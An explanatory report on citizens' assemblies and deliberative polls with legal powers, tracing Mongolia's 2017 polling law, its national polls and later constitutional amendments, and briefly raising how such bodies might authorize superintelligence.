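# Deliberative polls and citizens' councils with legal powers, and their possible use in authorizing superintelligence

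## Random selection, deliberative polls and the legal powers such bodies can hold

Sortition is the choice of a public body's members by lottery. Ancient Athens relied on it, and since about the 1970s governments in a number of countries have revived it on a small scale. They pick a few dozen or a few hundred residents by lot, have them hear evidence on a public question and discuss it, and then ask for their views. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Most mini-publics only advise, and most exist because the government of the day wanted one. Only 14 of the 289 cases that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathered for a 2020 report came from standing arrangements, according to Chwalisz in *Reimagining democratic institutions*.

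A few laws give mini-publics a formal role. In Mongolia, a 2017 statute requires a deliberative poll, one kind of mini-public, before certain public decisions. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community voted in 2019 to set up a permanent citizens' council. It matters a good deal what such laws oblige anyone to do once the citizens have spoken, and that depends partly on how the group is formed and what it produces.

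### How the lottery works

The simplest lottery would give every resident the same chance of a seat, but people can decline. Some kinds of people decline more often than others, so a panel drawn evenly from those who accept would probably be older and better educated than the population, as Flanigan and Volić (2026) explain in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*. Organisers therefore use a stratified lottery, in which they invite a large random sample of people and draw the panel from those who volunteer, under quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. Madrid ran one in 2019 for its City Observatory, a citizens' body attached to the city council. The council wrote to 30,000 households, 1,135 people volunteered, and the lottery selected 49 of them, balanced by gender, age and part of the city.

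Quotas make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. In Madrid, 1,135 people volunteered for 49 seats, so their average chance was about 4.3%. If few young men volunteer and a quota requires a fixed number of them, each has a much better chance than average. Volunteers' chances always add up to the number of seats, so someone else's chance must be worse. Many lotteries can satisfy the same quotas, and the algorithms that Flanigan and Volić survey look for the one that makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow. More equal chances are fairer, and they also give volunteers less to gain by lying about their age or schooling.

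Because the quotas overlap (one person counts towards the age, sex and region targets at once), finding a panel that meets all of them is computationally hard in the worst case, but software can do it in practice. Organisers used one free platform, Panelot, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025. Organisers can also let outsiders check the draw by publishing a list of acceptable panels in advance and then picking one at random, with each panel equally likely. This matters more for a panel with legal power than for an advisory one, because the losing side has a stronger reason to dispute how the panel's members were chosen.

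Quotas cannot balance traits that they leave out. A panel can match the census on age and education and still contain too many people who like politics or already care about the topic, because they are the most likely to answer the invitation letter.

### The steps of a deliberative poll

The deliberative poll offers a partial check on this problem. James Fishkin, a professor at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?* counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

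A deliberative poll begins as an ordinary opinion poll. Researchers survey a random sample of the population, then invite everyone in the sample to a weekend of discussion. Because the survey includes people who later decline the invitation, researchers can compare them with those who attend, in both opinions and demographics.

Those who accept receive a briefing document with the arguments for and against each proposal, which is also published so that anyone can complain about its balance. At the event, the organisers randomly assign participants to small groups, each with a trained moderator, according to a Stanford University flyer. The groups discuss the proposals and agree on questions to put to experts and politicians with opposing views in plenary sessions. At the end, every participant fills in the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Fishkin and Luskin's *The Academic debate*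 describes some polls that add a questionnaire on arrival.

A deliberative poll reports the percentage of participants who held each view before and after deliberating. At a London event on political reform in 2010, support for full disclosure of politicians' and officials' contacts with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%, while support for giving local government more powers over decisions and taxes rose from 53% to 67%. In Poznań in 2009, the share of participants who wanted a private operator to run the city's football stadium rose from 28% to 48%. Shifts of this size are common in Stanford's published results.

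Stanford presents the final figures as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. The whole public never gets that chance, and the claim is only as reliable as the briefing and the choice of experts. The same sample might well reach different conclusions after reading a slanted briefing. Whoever controls the briefing and chooses the experts has real influence over the result, so a law that relies on the result has to specify who that is.

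Sampling error also matters. Deliberative polls have typically had at least about 200 participants, and an American one in 1996 had 466. For a random sample of 300, the usual 95% margin of error is just under 6 points either way, so a final result of 53% in favour does not establish that most of an informed public would agree. This uncertainty is a bigger problem if a statute attaches a consequence to crossing 50% than if the result is only advisory.

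### How a citizens' assembly differs

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. Its members learn about the subject and look for common ground, according to *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method. Chwalisz (2021), in *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy*, calls their goal "rough consensus", meaning a proposal that a large share of the members can at least live with. Members vote as a step towards consensus, or as a fallback when they can't reach it.

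Fishkin's method deliberately avoids this aim. He argued in Stanford News' *Collaboration at Stanford leads to Mongolian parliament passing law* that confidential questionnaires remove the pressure jurors feel to side with the majority when they need a verdict. Assemblies can use secret ballots too, so the contrast is slightly less clear in practice. Members of Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2013, which included 66 citizens and 33 elected politicians, discussed proposals together and then voted on them privately.

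For someone drafting a law, the larger difference is probably who writes the text. In a deliberative poll, other people write the questions beforehand, and participants cannot amend them or attach conditions. An assembly can approve a proposal with conditions, or conclude that the government asked the wrong question. Its answer gives politicians more guidance but is harder to build into a legal test. A court can see whether 60% of participants agreed with a printed sentence, but it would have more difficulty deciding whether a twelve-page set of recommendations amounts to approval.

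### What a law can empower the group to do

Laws have given these bodies several distinct powers, listed here from weaker to stronger. One body can hold more than one of them.

- An authority must convene the group. In Gdańsk, 5,000 signatures oblige the mayor to organise a citizens' assembly, as Chwalisz (2019), in *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*, reports.
- The group chooses the topic, which is called agenda power. The Citizens' Council of Ostbelgien, Belgium's German-speaking community, decides what separate citizens' panels will discuss.
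- Politicians must debate the recommendations and give reasons, a duty to respond. The Brussels regional parliament has six months to publish what it has decided about proposals from its joint committees of members and residents.
- The group can send a question to referendum. Madrid's City Observatory could put citizens' proposals to a vote of the whole city.
- The group must meet before a later decision can lawfully follow, which makes it a precondition. Mongolia's 2017 law requires a deliberative poll before a constitutional amendment, in the summary that Stanford News gave when it passed.
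- The group decides outright. In Michigan, 13 residents whose names come out of a lottery adopt the maps of electoral districts, and those maps become law.

A citizens' body has the final say only if it has the power to decide. A parliament with a duty to respond can listen to the citizens, explain its reasons and do the opposite. Where a citizens' body is a precondition for a decision, the law may require either that the group meet or that it agree, and the two can look alike in a summary. Mongolia's law requires that a deliberative poll take place, which is a much weaker condition than requiring the participants' approval.

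Even a legal duty to convene a deliberative body can be loosely defined. Since 2020, the Australian state of Victoria has required its local councils to use "deliberative engagement practices" when they draw up four planning documents. The act lists features of good design, such as representativeness and access to information, but Chwalisz notes that it does not define the practices. A body's legal power is also a poor guide to its influence. An Irish citizens' assembly could only make recommendations, but it proposed repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

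Michigan's redistricting commission is the strongest case on the list but the least like a mini-public. Under the Michigan Constitution's *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts*, residents apply to serve, and the secretary of state also mails applications to at least 10,000 voters picked at random. A weighted lottery reduces the applicants to 200, in separate pools for each major party and for people who affiliate with neither. Four party leaders in the legislature may then strike up to 20 names in total, and a final draw fills the 13 seats. Thirteen people are too few to mirror the state's population, and the design aims instead to balance the parties and keep politicians from drawing the districts.

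### Who can take the power away

The legal instrument behind a mini-public determines who can abolish it. An executive directive offers the weakest protection. After residents of Ulaanbaatar ranked 14 infrastructure projects at a deliberative poll in December 2015, the mayor ordered the city's borrowing to follow their ranking. A later mayor could presumably have withdrawn that order with a signature. The Brussels committees rest on parliament's internal rules, which parliament can rewrite. Undoing a statute takes a vote of the legislature, as happened in 2011 when Denmark abolished its publicly funded technology board by law.

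Madrid passed the regulation creating its citizens' Observatory in January 2019 and drew its members by lot in March. The city government changed in May, and by February 2020 the Observatory was once again a body of politicians and civil servants. Chwalisz sees this as a reason to embed such bodies in policy and legislation, but concedes that legal rules change too unless politicians across the spectrum support them. The concession seems more important, because the Observatory did have a legal basis, but the next majority on the same council could rewrite it.

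The French Public Health Code requires a public debate before any proposed reform on bioethics. Another article requires that debate to include conferences of citizens chosen to represent society in its diversity. In 2012, although neither article had been repealed, the French Senate began debating a bill from one of its members, Jacques Mézard, to replace the ban in principle on embryo research with a system of permits. No such public debate had taken place. In a written reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government took the position that the article requiring a prior debate could not block the bill.

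More than sixty deputies challenged the finished law before the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, arguing that parliament had used a member's bill to avoid the requirement. The Council rejected the complaint on 1 August 2013, in a ruling reproduced in *Décision du Conseil constitutionnel n°2013-674 du 1er août 2013* (2013) on the legal website of AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. It held that the article applies to government bills and has only the rank of an ordinary statute. The constitution gives members of parliament the same right as the prime minister to propose laws, and no rule of higher rank prevented them from passing this one.

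So the requirement had two gaps. It did not cover members' bills, and parliament could override it with another ordinary statute. Rewording the article to cover members' bills would have closed only the first gap. The duty still had some effect when a government was willing to follow it. The French Ministry of Health (2017) cited both articles in planning the national debate that ran from late 2017 to spring 2018.

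Michigan's voters blocked most of these routes in 2018 by writing the commission into the state constitution. The legislature may not alter or abolish the commission, or set up another body to do the same work. Lawmakers also cannot easily underfund it, because the constitution sets a minimum budget and lets the commission sue for adequate resources.

### The default rule

A law of this kind also needs a default rule for when the citizens say no, cannot agree, or never meet. The Michigan Constitution has an unusually complete one for disagreement over electoral maps. To be adopted, a map needs a majority of the commission, including at least two members from each major party and two from neither. If no map gets that majority, each commissioner may submit one, and all the commissioners rank them. The map with the most points wins, provided that enough commissioners who don't share its author's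 affiliation rank it in the top half. If no map meets that test, the secretary of state picks one of the submitted maps at random. The procedure has to produce a map because the state needs districts for its next election. For a decision that a country could leave unmade, the drafters could make refusal the default.

A panel's legal power also depends on what happens if it never meets. If a statute forbids a ministry to license a technology until a citizens' panel has approved it, whoever controls the convening can block the licence by never calling the panel. A ministry may lose nothing, however, by ignoring a statute that merely tells it to convene a panel first and attaches no consequence. Michigan deals with inaction through fixed dates and a state supreme court that can order officials to do their jobs. The French code has a milder backstop, requiring the national ethics committee to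 hold the public debate at least once every five years when no reform is pending.

These questions have recently come up about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reprints in full a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement includes no method for determining whether the public has agreed.

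## Mongolia's 2017 law and its first national deliberative poll

Mongolia held its first deliberative poll to decide what its capital should borrow money for. On 12 and 13 December 2015, 317 randomly chosen residents of Ulaanbaatar discussed 14 large projects from the city's master plan, according to Stanford University's *Mongolia's First Deliberative Poll*. When Fishkin agreed to help, he asked for a committee drawn from both major parties, so the mayor, E. Bat-Uul of the Democratic Party, co-chaired it with Gombojav Zandanshatar of the Mongolian People's Party. Zandanshatar, a former foreign minister, had met Fishkin as a visiting scholar at Stanford and translated one of his books into Mongolian.

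Local media had reported that the mayor wanted a metro. Stanford News reports that the metro became less popular once participants saw its estimated cost, and that repairs to the heating and insulation of the city's schools ranked first. In a comparison of several such polls, the Sylff fellowship programme (2016) lists Ulaanbaatar among those in which more participants answered factual questions correctly at the end.

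This result was easy to act on because the mayor had promised during the event to follow it, and a ranking of 14 projects can be used directly as an order of spending. It is harder to let a poll decide a question such as whether parliament should have a second chamber, because someone still has to write the constitutional text afterwards.

Zandanshatar then used the Ulaanbaatar poll to win over colleagues in the national parliament, the State Great Hural. His party had won 65 of the 76 seats in the 2016 election with 45% of the vote. Amending the constitution takes three quarters of all members, or 57 votes, so the party could do it alone, but it had promised in its manifesto to ask the people first. According to *Mongolia’s (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* (Odonkhuu, 2017), the party thought that a deliberative poll, a public discussion, a referendum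 or some mixture of them would keep that promise. It had reason to be careful, because parliament had passed the constitution's only previous amendments, in 2000, behind closed doors. People across the country disliked those amendments, partly because there had been so little debate, according to the Asia Foundation's *Deliberative Polling and the Future of Mongolia’s Constitution* (2017).

### When a poll is compulsory

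Parliament passed the Law on Deliberative Polling on 9 February 2017. On the same day, it changed a 2010 law on the procedure for amending the constitution. The two laws differ on when a poll must take place.

The new law is broader. According to *Legal framework for citizen participation* (Badnaa, 2025), it requires a deliberative poll for three kinds of decision: whether there are grounds for parliament to consider amending the constitution, and, at the local level, projects paid for by the Local Development Fund and the planning of public parks and green spaces in towns. Officials may also hold polls on other subjects, and residents can ask for one. The relevant authority must consider a request and reach a decision if it comes from upwards of 500 residents in the capital, 300 in a city district, 100 in a province or 50 in a rural county.

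The law also sets some of the polling method. Participants get their travel and accommodation paid but no fee, according to Participedia's *Nationwide Deliberative Polling on Constitutional Amendment of Mongolia, 2017*, a student's case study in an online database of public participation. Parliament of Mongolia's *Commencement of the Deliberative Meetings* (2023) describes a later poll in which at least half of the people interviewed in the first survey go on to the second stage, again chosen at random. A Deliberative Council develops the questions, nominates the experts and makes recommendations from the results. Its members must be independent professionals with relevant knowledge and experience.

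Local authorities may not hold all the polls the law requires. Badnaa cites a monitoring study of participation clauses across Mongolian legislation, which found that 30% were fully effective in practice, 44% were partly effective and 26% had no effect.

The 2010 law has a much shorter reach. Clause 5.3.3, which the February changes added to Parliament of Mongolia's *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах журмын тухай* (2010), calls for a poll on amendments to only four provisions of the constitution:

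- Article 5(4), on the state's regulation of the economy.
- Article 20, which makes the State Great Hural the highest organ of state power and gives it alone the power to legislate.
- Article 30(1), which makes the president head of state and the embodiment of national unity.
- Article 41(1), which has the prime minister lead the government and answer to parliament for carrying out the laws.

Stanford News and the Asia Foundation both say the reform requires a poll before any amendment to the constitution. That is a fair reading of the Law on Deliberative Polling, but it is too broad for clause 5.3.3. A government that wanted to change the rules on judges without a poll would presumably rely on the list of four in clause 5.3.3, and its opponents would rely on the Law on Deliberative Polling.

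The law also requires a poll on some amendments that nobody may lawfully propose. Half of the provisions listed in clause 5.3.3, Articles 20 and 30(1), are among those that clause 5.2.2 forbids anyone to amend. Other clauses bar the president, the government and members of parliament from proposing a bill on anything that 5.2.2 protects.

This may be a drafting error. Parliament edited the protected list on the same day that it added the poll requirement. The edited list covers Article 5(1) to (3) and Article 41(2), but not the neighbouring paragraphs that need a poll. Perhaps the drafters meant to release all four provisions and missed two. A lawyer could also argue that the newer, more specific clause prevails. The current text may differ from this February 2017 wording, because the state gazette of 24 May 2017 lists a further change to the procedure law (Parliament of Mongolia, 2017).

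The 2010 law does not cover a completely new constitution, and it counts a change to 35% or more of the articles as a revision of the whole document. A wholesale rewrite therefore does not need the poll that clause 5.3.3 requires for even a small change to the prime minister's role.

### What follows a yes or a no

Under clause 5.3.4, if a poll supports amending one of the four provisions, parliament must take the matter up and, if necessary, set up a working group to draft a bill. It does not have to pass anything. The clause does not define "support". Participants in the 2017 poll rated each proposal from 0 to 10, so somebody had to decide how high a rating counted as support and how many such ratings were enough.

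A favourable poll also does not guarantee a debate. Under clause 6.2, parliament may not discuss an amendment until the president, the government or a member of parliament has submitted a bill. A working group can draft one, but clause 5.3.4 does not name anyone who must submit it. With members of parliament in the working group, this is unlikely to cause trouble unless they dislike the result.

Neither clause covers what happens if most participants oppose an amendment. On a plain reading, parliament has done its duty once the poll has taken place and may still pass the amendment. The same law is far more precise about referendums. If most voters reject an amendment, or if fewer than half of the electorate turn out, the amendment fails and parliament may not reconsider it for eight years. The drafters of the 2017 clauses could have used this rule as a model and given deliberative polls a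 milder effect, such as a delay of one or two years.

It is also unclear what happens if parliament skips the poll. No clause declares an amendment void for lack of one. The 2010 law treats any attempt to amend the constitution outside the law's procedure as an offence against the constitutional order, but that clause would apply only if a court found that the missing poll took the amendment outside the procedure. Clause 5.3 makes this harder to argue, because it presents the poll as one of several ways to respect public participation, alongside letting citizens comment freely on the draft.

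Both laws are ordinary statutes, like the French provisions on bioethics, and parliament soon showed how easily it could change such statutes. The working group on the constitution wanted to hold a referendum on its draft alongside the presidential election on 26 June 2017. The referendum law required 65 days' notice, and the deadline had passed in April, so on 2 June parliament cut the notice period to 21 days. According to Odonkhuu, parliament dropped the plan only after critics objected that voters could not learn about the amendments in three weeks.

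### The weekend of 29 and 30 April 2017

Parliament of Mongolia's *Монгол Улсын Үндсэн хуульд нэмэлт, өөрчлөлт оруулах асуудлаар анхдугаар зөвлөлдөх санал асуулга* (2017), a resolution of 7 April, ordered the first national poll, set a budget of 250 million tögrög (roughly 100,000 US dollars at the time) and named the eight members of the Deliberative Council. They included a former foreign minister, the president of the chamber of commerce, a professor of law, an adviser to a network of women's organisations and the head lama of the country's main Buddhist monastery. The council had 22 days until the event. According to Participedia, interviewers started taking the questionnaire around the country in early April, so the council must have had little time to work on it.

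An annex to the resolution set an agenda of 14 proposals under six themes. Some were specific, such as allowing no more than a third of cabinet ministers to sit in parliament, or having the members of parliament and of the provincial and capital councils elect the president for a single six-year term. Others were closer to aims, such as improving the career structure of the civil service. The agenda went well beyond the four provisions in clause 5.3.3 and covered the courts, the civil service and local government. It also included a second chamber, which could hardly be created without changing Article 20. Parliament was therefore asking the public about a change that its own procedure law, read literally, prohibited.

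The National Statistical Office selected 1,568 households at random within geographical areas and one adult in each household. Interviewers completed 1,515 interviews, the office invited 785 of those people to the capital, and 669 took part in the whole weekend. *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017) reports these figures. The participants were 85% of those invited and about 43% of the original sample, which is very high for an event that required many of them to spend a full day on a bus.

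The sample may have had two small flaws. Fishkin and Zandanshatar write that every adult had an equal chance of selection. But if the office chose one adult per household, a person living alone had a better chance than one who lived with four other adults, unless the statisticians corrected for it. According to Participedia's case study, the office also drew the 785 only from people who had said they could travel. If so, anyone who could not leave home for several days had no chance of a place, and the 85% slightly overstates the response.

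The weekend followed the usual format of a deliberative poll, and the sessions with experts aired live on television. The first questionnaire had 83 items, 69 of them about the six themes, and the final questionnaire added questions about the event.

### How opinions moved

The biggest change concerned the second chamber, as the percentages that Fishkin and Zandanshatar report make clear.

| Proposal or argument | Agreed before | Agreed after |
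| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a parliament with two chambers | 61% | 30% |
| A second chamber would oversee the lower house effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The same parties would control both chambers | 43% | 59% |
| Limit the president to a single six-year term | 61.5% | 41% |
| Have members of parliament and local councils elect the president | 36% | 33% |
| A president elected in this way would be acceptable to all sides | 55% | 38% |
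| Let the prime minister appoint and dismiss the cabinet | 57% | 73% |

With 669 participants, the usual margin of error is just under 4 points either way, and most of these shifts are much larger. Participants' answers about their reasons make the fall in support for a second chamber easier to believe. They initially thought that a second chamber would keep the first in check, but by the end many thought that the same parties would run both. The share who worried that it would create too many politicians also rose from 48% to 57%.

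Deliberation made much less difference to the proposal to end direct elections for president. Only 36% supported it beforehand, so an ordinary opinion poll would have given much the same result at lower cost. Support did fall for the single six-year term, which a clear majority had favored at the start.

Nine of the ten most popular proposals at the end aimed for honest, accountable and merit-based government, mainly by protecting the civil service and the judiciary. Many of them had also been popular at the start. The other proposal concerned the prime minister's power over the cabinet.

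Members of the ruling Mongolian People's Party had mostly favoured the indirect election of the president, and the most prominent supporters of the second chamber were in the opposition Democratic Party. The Deliberative Council sent its recommendations to parliament on 3 May, and the draft amendments that followed contained neither proposal. Fishkin and Zandanshatar infer that the poll screened out both proposals.

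That is plausible, but the omission of indirect election is better evidence for it than the omission of the second chamber. The second chamber was mainly the opposition's idea, and the ruling party, with 65 of 76 seats, gave up little by dropping it. The ruling party had the votes to pass indirect election, and clause 5.3.4 would not have prevented it. But 84% of those polled had agreed before deliberating that a directly elected president can better speak for all the people, so any party might have hesitated to end direct election, with or without a deliberative poll.

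### Was the poll fair?

Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu, who teaches constitutional law at the National University of Mongolia, published his criticisms in June 2017. Fishkin and Zandanshatar, who had both helped run the process, replied on the same website in September. Fishkin's centre at Stanford advised the statistical office, and Zandanshatar had proposed the law in parliament while serving as a senior adviser to that centre. Their article describes them as insiders. They knew the event at first hand, but their reputations were also at stake, so the parts of their reply that outsiders can check deserve the most weight.

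Odonkhuu's main complaint is that the parliamentary majority controlled the process. It chose all the themes and appointed the whole council, and although the law requires members to be independent, nothing protected their independence after their appointment. Fishkin and Zandanshatar respond that two cross-party working groups prepared the agenda after extensive public consultation, and that distinguished civic leaders had final authority over the process. This shows that the ruling party consulted others, but they do not dispute who held the power, and the resolution of 7 April confirms that parliament appointed the council and adopted the themes by the same vote. A better defence is that a proposal the ruling party favoured was defeated, which would probably not have happened in a rigged poll.

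Control of the agenda still matters even when individual proposals can fail, because participants can only judge what is on the list. The Asia Foundation describes a woman from a remote northern province who left the event wanting to elect her own governor. The item on local governors in parliament's list would instead have had higher officials appoint the lowest tier.

Parliament later changed how it filled the council, at least in part. For the second national poll, in 2023, the Parliament of Mongolia lists council members nominated by trade unions, a youth organisation and a constitutional law institute. The institute nominated a researcher named O. Munkhsaikhan, who is apparently the same person as the critic.

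The two sides also disagree about when participants received the briefing booklet. Odonkhuu says it was unavailable until the day of the event. Fishkin and Zandanshatar say virtually all participants got it either before the weekend or on arrival, and that they saw people using it in the small groups. They do not say how many had it in advance, and according to Participedia, everyone received it on the first morning, 29 April. Anyone who got the 59-page booklet on arrival had little time to read it before the discussions began, so the criticism holds for an unknown share of participants.

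Odonkhuu argues that the booklet was unbalanced. It spent five pages on a proposed State Control Organization, a new constitutional body to supervise officials, and only one or two on each of the other issues. It also described the proposed organization as "the best model" and as a good fit for Asian customary law. Fishkin and Zandanshatar point out that each of the 18 proposals in the booklet had a page setting out the main arguments for and against side by side, and that moderators directed participants to it. This safeguard probably limited the damage. But Fishkin and Zandanshatar do not contest the five pages or the praise, and a table of arguments alongside several pages of advocacy does not give readers balanced information about the proposed organization.

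Odonkhuu adds that almost all the experts who spoke about the Public Service Council favoured writing it into the constitution. The reply gives no list of speakers or positions to rebut this. It relies instead on participants' ratings, in which 82.5% found the sessions with experts valuable and 79.4% found the briefing materials valuable. Such ratings are weak evidence of balance, because people who have heard one side of an argument often do not know what they missed. Only 67.8% of participants agreed that their moderator had tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments, and 17.2%, about 115 people, thought the moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

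Neither side mentions the opening speech. In *Opening remarks by Chairman of the State Great Hural (Parliament) of Mongolia*, the speaker of parliament, Enkhbold, told participants that most citizens in recent surveys thought an amendment was necessary. The surveys came from working groups in the government and the ruling party's caucus. He quoted figures on several of the topics participants would discuss, including 96.7% who saw insufficient checks and balances and 57.3% who approved of the prime minister forming the government. Organizers of deliberative polls train moderators to hide their views so they don't steer the groups. Telling participants at the start what most citizens think works against this aim, though nobody can say how much it affected the results.

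The reply is strongest on the wording of the questions. Odonkhuu had quoted three that he considered leading. Fishkin and Zandanshatar say that two of them do not appear in the questionnaire and that he quoted the third without its neutral opening. Readers can check this in the questionnaire, which is online in Mongolian and English. Each proposal came with the same introduction, which told people they could skip anything they had not thought about, and the same scale from strong opposition to strong support. Other items put opposing views at the two ends of a scale, for example that the chance of re-election makes a president more political, or that it makes a president more accountable. These are standard survey formats and hard to call leading.

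However, a question can be balanced in form and still be too vague to act on. Odonkhuu reports that participants favoured clarifying the principles for appointing judges, and that the working group cited this when it proposed that parliament, instead of the president, appoint Supreme Court judges. Parliament's list of themes does include the phrase about clarifying principles. Hardly anyone would oppose clearer principles, and a person who wants them could easily object to parliament making the appointments. The reply does not address this criticism, which seems to me the most serious.

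The working group also treated favourable answers about official accountability as support for putting a new body, the State Control Organization, in the constitution. The Deliberative Council had reported that participants received information about means and mechanisms of accountability, but not about founding a constitutional organisation. This case is less clear than that of the judges, because parliament's list of themes did mention a constitutional body for accountability.

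Under clause 5.3.4, parliament must take up a matter that participants supported, but a working group may write the text without returning to them for approval. In 2017 the speaker set up a working group of 26 members from the majority and minority parties on 5 May, and it delivered its draft on 25 May. Parliament then invited public comments until 10 September, but kept the right to change or reject whatever the group proposed next.

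## Mongolia's constitutional amendments since the first poll

Parliament has amended Mongolia's constitution three times since the 2017 poll, in November 2019, August 2022 and May 2023. It held a national deliberative poll before each of the 2019 and 2023 amendments. In 2022 the final vote came ten days after a court ruling, and there is no report of a poll.

### How much of the poll reached the 2019 text

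The draft amendments went through several more rounds of consultation in the two and a half years between the first poll and the vote. Odonkhuu (2020) describes the main ones in *Mongolia’s Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms*. Parliament collected comments from 327,375 citizens on the first draft, and a group of constitutional scholars sent recommendations in May 2018. The bill that parliament took up in June 2019 covered 20 of the constitution's 70 articles. Another 40,930 people then joined discussions that members of parliament held in their constituencies.

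In 2017 the working group proposed that parliament appoint the Supreme Court, citing poll participants' wish for clearer principles on appointing judges. This was a doubtful use of the poll, and the revised draft, which coincided with these later rounds, dropped the proposal.

In July 2019 President Battulga unexpectedly submitted a rival draft that would have increased the president's powers. He probably had no right to, because clause 7.1.1 of the law on amending the constitution bars presidents from proposing changes to their own powers. Parliament nevertheless set up a working group, headed by Battulga, to reconcile the two drafts. He also wanted a presidential system of government. Researchers had told participants in the 2017 poll that such a change was not viable, according to the Mongolian Embassy in Turkey (2017).

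The ruling Mongolian People's Party then passed a resolution to put parliament's draft to a referendum, possibly alongside an early parliamentary election. The opposition Democratic Party was not ready for an election and opposed the referendum. Battulga tried to add a question on whether the country should have a presidential or a parliamentary system, and later vetoed the referendum, citing legal irregularities and a lack of consensus. Parliament accepted the veto in October. *Verfassungsreform in der Mongolei steigert Resilienz des politischen Systems* (Nelle, 2020) attributes parliament's acceptance partly to timing, since an election was due in June 2020 and parliament may not amend the constitution in the six months before one. On 11 October parliament also changed the procedure law so that a referendum on a constitutional text cannot include any other question.

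Parliament passed the amendments on 14 November. Four of the proposals from the 2017 poll are easy to follow through to the end.

| Proposal | Agreed after deliberating in 2017 | Outcome in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the prime minister appoint and dismiss the cabinet | 73% | Adopted |
| Limit the president to a single six-year term | 41% | Adopted |
| Have members of parliament and local councils elect the president | 33% | Not adopted |
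| Create a parliament with two chambers | 30% | Not adopted |

Three of the four outcomes match the poll. The exception is the single six-year presidential term, which lost about a third of its support during the weekend but went into the constitution anyway. Parliament kept direct presidential elections, but the 2017 agenda had paired the single term with indirect election, so some participants may have been reacting to the combination. Still, the procedure law did not prevent parliament from adopting a change that most participants did not support.

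The match on the prime minister's power over the cabinet is weaker evidence of the poll's influence than it looks, because that power was one of three changes the Democratic Party demanded in the autumn of 2019, and it got into the text through a deal between the parties. The other two were a mixed electoral system, in which some members represent districts and others come from party lists, and the indirect election of the president by parliament. The negotiators accepted the mixed system and rejected indirect election, but the final amendments included neither.

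Zandanshatar, who was speaker of parliament by 2019, sees a much larger effect. In a letter to Fishkin, he wrote that most of the major changes can be traced to issues citizens discussed at the poll. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*, an article from the university centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory, quotes the letter. He is probably right that the topics match, but the amendments would have covered them without any poll. Nelle notes that the ruling party had campaigned in 2016 on more stable and accountable institutions, stronger local government and a share for citizens in the country's mineral wealth, and the amendments deal with all of these.

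### Ten days in August 2022

The 2017 agenda had also included a proposal to let no more than a third of cabinet ministers sit in parliament. A version of it became the second sentence of Article 39.1, which took effect in May 2020 and allowed only the prime minister and up to four other members of the government to keep their seats.

On 15 August 2022 the Constitutional Court struck that sentence down. Lawyers and people who had helped write the 1992 constitution heavily criticized the ruling, according to Odonkhuu (2023), *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* The Court had previously reviewed only whether parliament followed the right procedure when it amended the constitution, but this time it relied on a doctrine that amendments that damage the constitution's basic structure are invalid.

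Parliament chose to confirm the ruling rather than defend its own amendment, but the procedure law prohibits a second amendment on the same matter within eight years. On 24 August, parliament added a special procedure for amendments that follow a ruling of the Court. It requires two readings instead of three and allows parliament to set aside the eight-year ban, the required opinions from the president and other institutions, and the minimum of seven working days between readings. Amendments still need the votes of three quarters of all members. Parliament deleted the sentence on 25 August.

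The prime minister then enlarged the cabinet from 16 ministers to 20, 14 of whom held seats in parliament, so the ruling party gained directly from the change.

Whether this broke the law on polls depends on which of the two 2017 texts applies. Article 39.1 is not among the four provisions in clause 5.3.3, so under that clause parliament could amend it without a poll. Under the broader Law on Deliberative Polling, at least as Badnaa and Stanford CDDRL describe it, parliament should have held one. The special procedure lists the rules that parliament may ignore, and the poll requirement is not among them. The government's side could reasonably argue that the Court had already annulled the sentence, leaving citizens nothing to deliberate about, though parliament clearly thought a formal amendment was still necessary.

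In practice, Parliament left little time between ordering a poll and holding it. Its first national poll took place 22 days after the resolution that ordered it, and its second took place nearly eight weeks after its resolution.

In the same days, parliament also prohibited the Constitutional Court from reviewing whether constitutional amendments are constitutional. If the ban covers procedure as well as content, as Odonkhuu's description suggests, it removed the most obvious way to enforce the polling requirement, and a citizen would have had trouble challenging the missing poll in court.

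### The second national poll

Preparations for the next amendment had begun before the August ruling. On 9 June 2022, 21 of Mongolia's 36 registered parties signed a declaration listing 13 possible changes, including a larger parliament and a mixed electoral system. On 27 June the Constitutional Court removed an obstacle to a mixed system by overruling its 2016 judgment that proportional representation violated the right to vote directly for members of parliament. In August parliament instructed the government to draft amendments on parliament's size and the electoral system by the end of the year.

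Parliament ordered a poll only afterwards, on 22 December. The topics came from a wider group than in 2017, when a parliamentary resolution had listed them. Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia* reports about 600 suggestions from experts and 500 from the public and organisations. Members of parliament in a working group chose the 11 members of the Deliberative Council from 136 nominees by secret vote, according to Parliament of Mongolia (2023). The day before, the plenary had sent the proposal back to committee after some members asked for women on the council.

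The council wrote 57 questions and took them to parliament's Standing Committee on State Structure. The committee recommended asking fewer, changed some of the wording and added a question about a complete revision of the constitution. After also hearing from civil society, the council sent 22 questions to the National Statistics Office. A parliamentary committee therefore helped decide what a supposedly independent council would ask, on a subject in which every member of parliament had a personal stake. This account comes from Odonkhuu, who was a member of the council. He does not say which of the original questions the committee objected to, so it is hard to tell whether it was editing the list or interfering with it.

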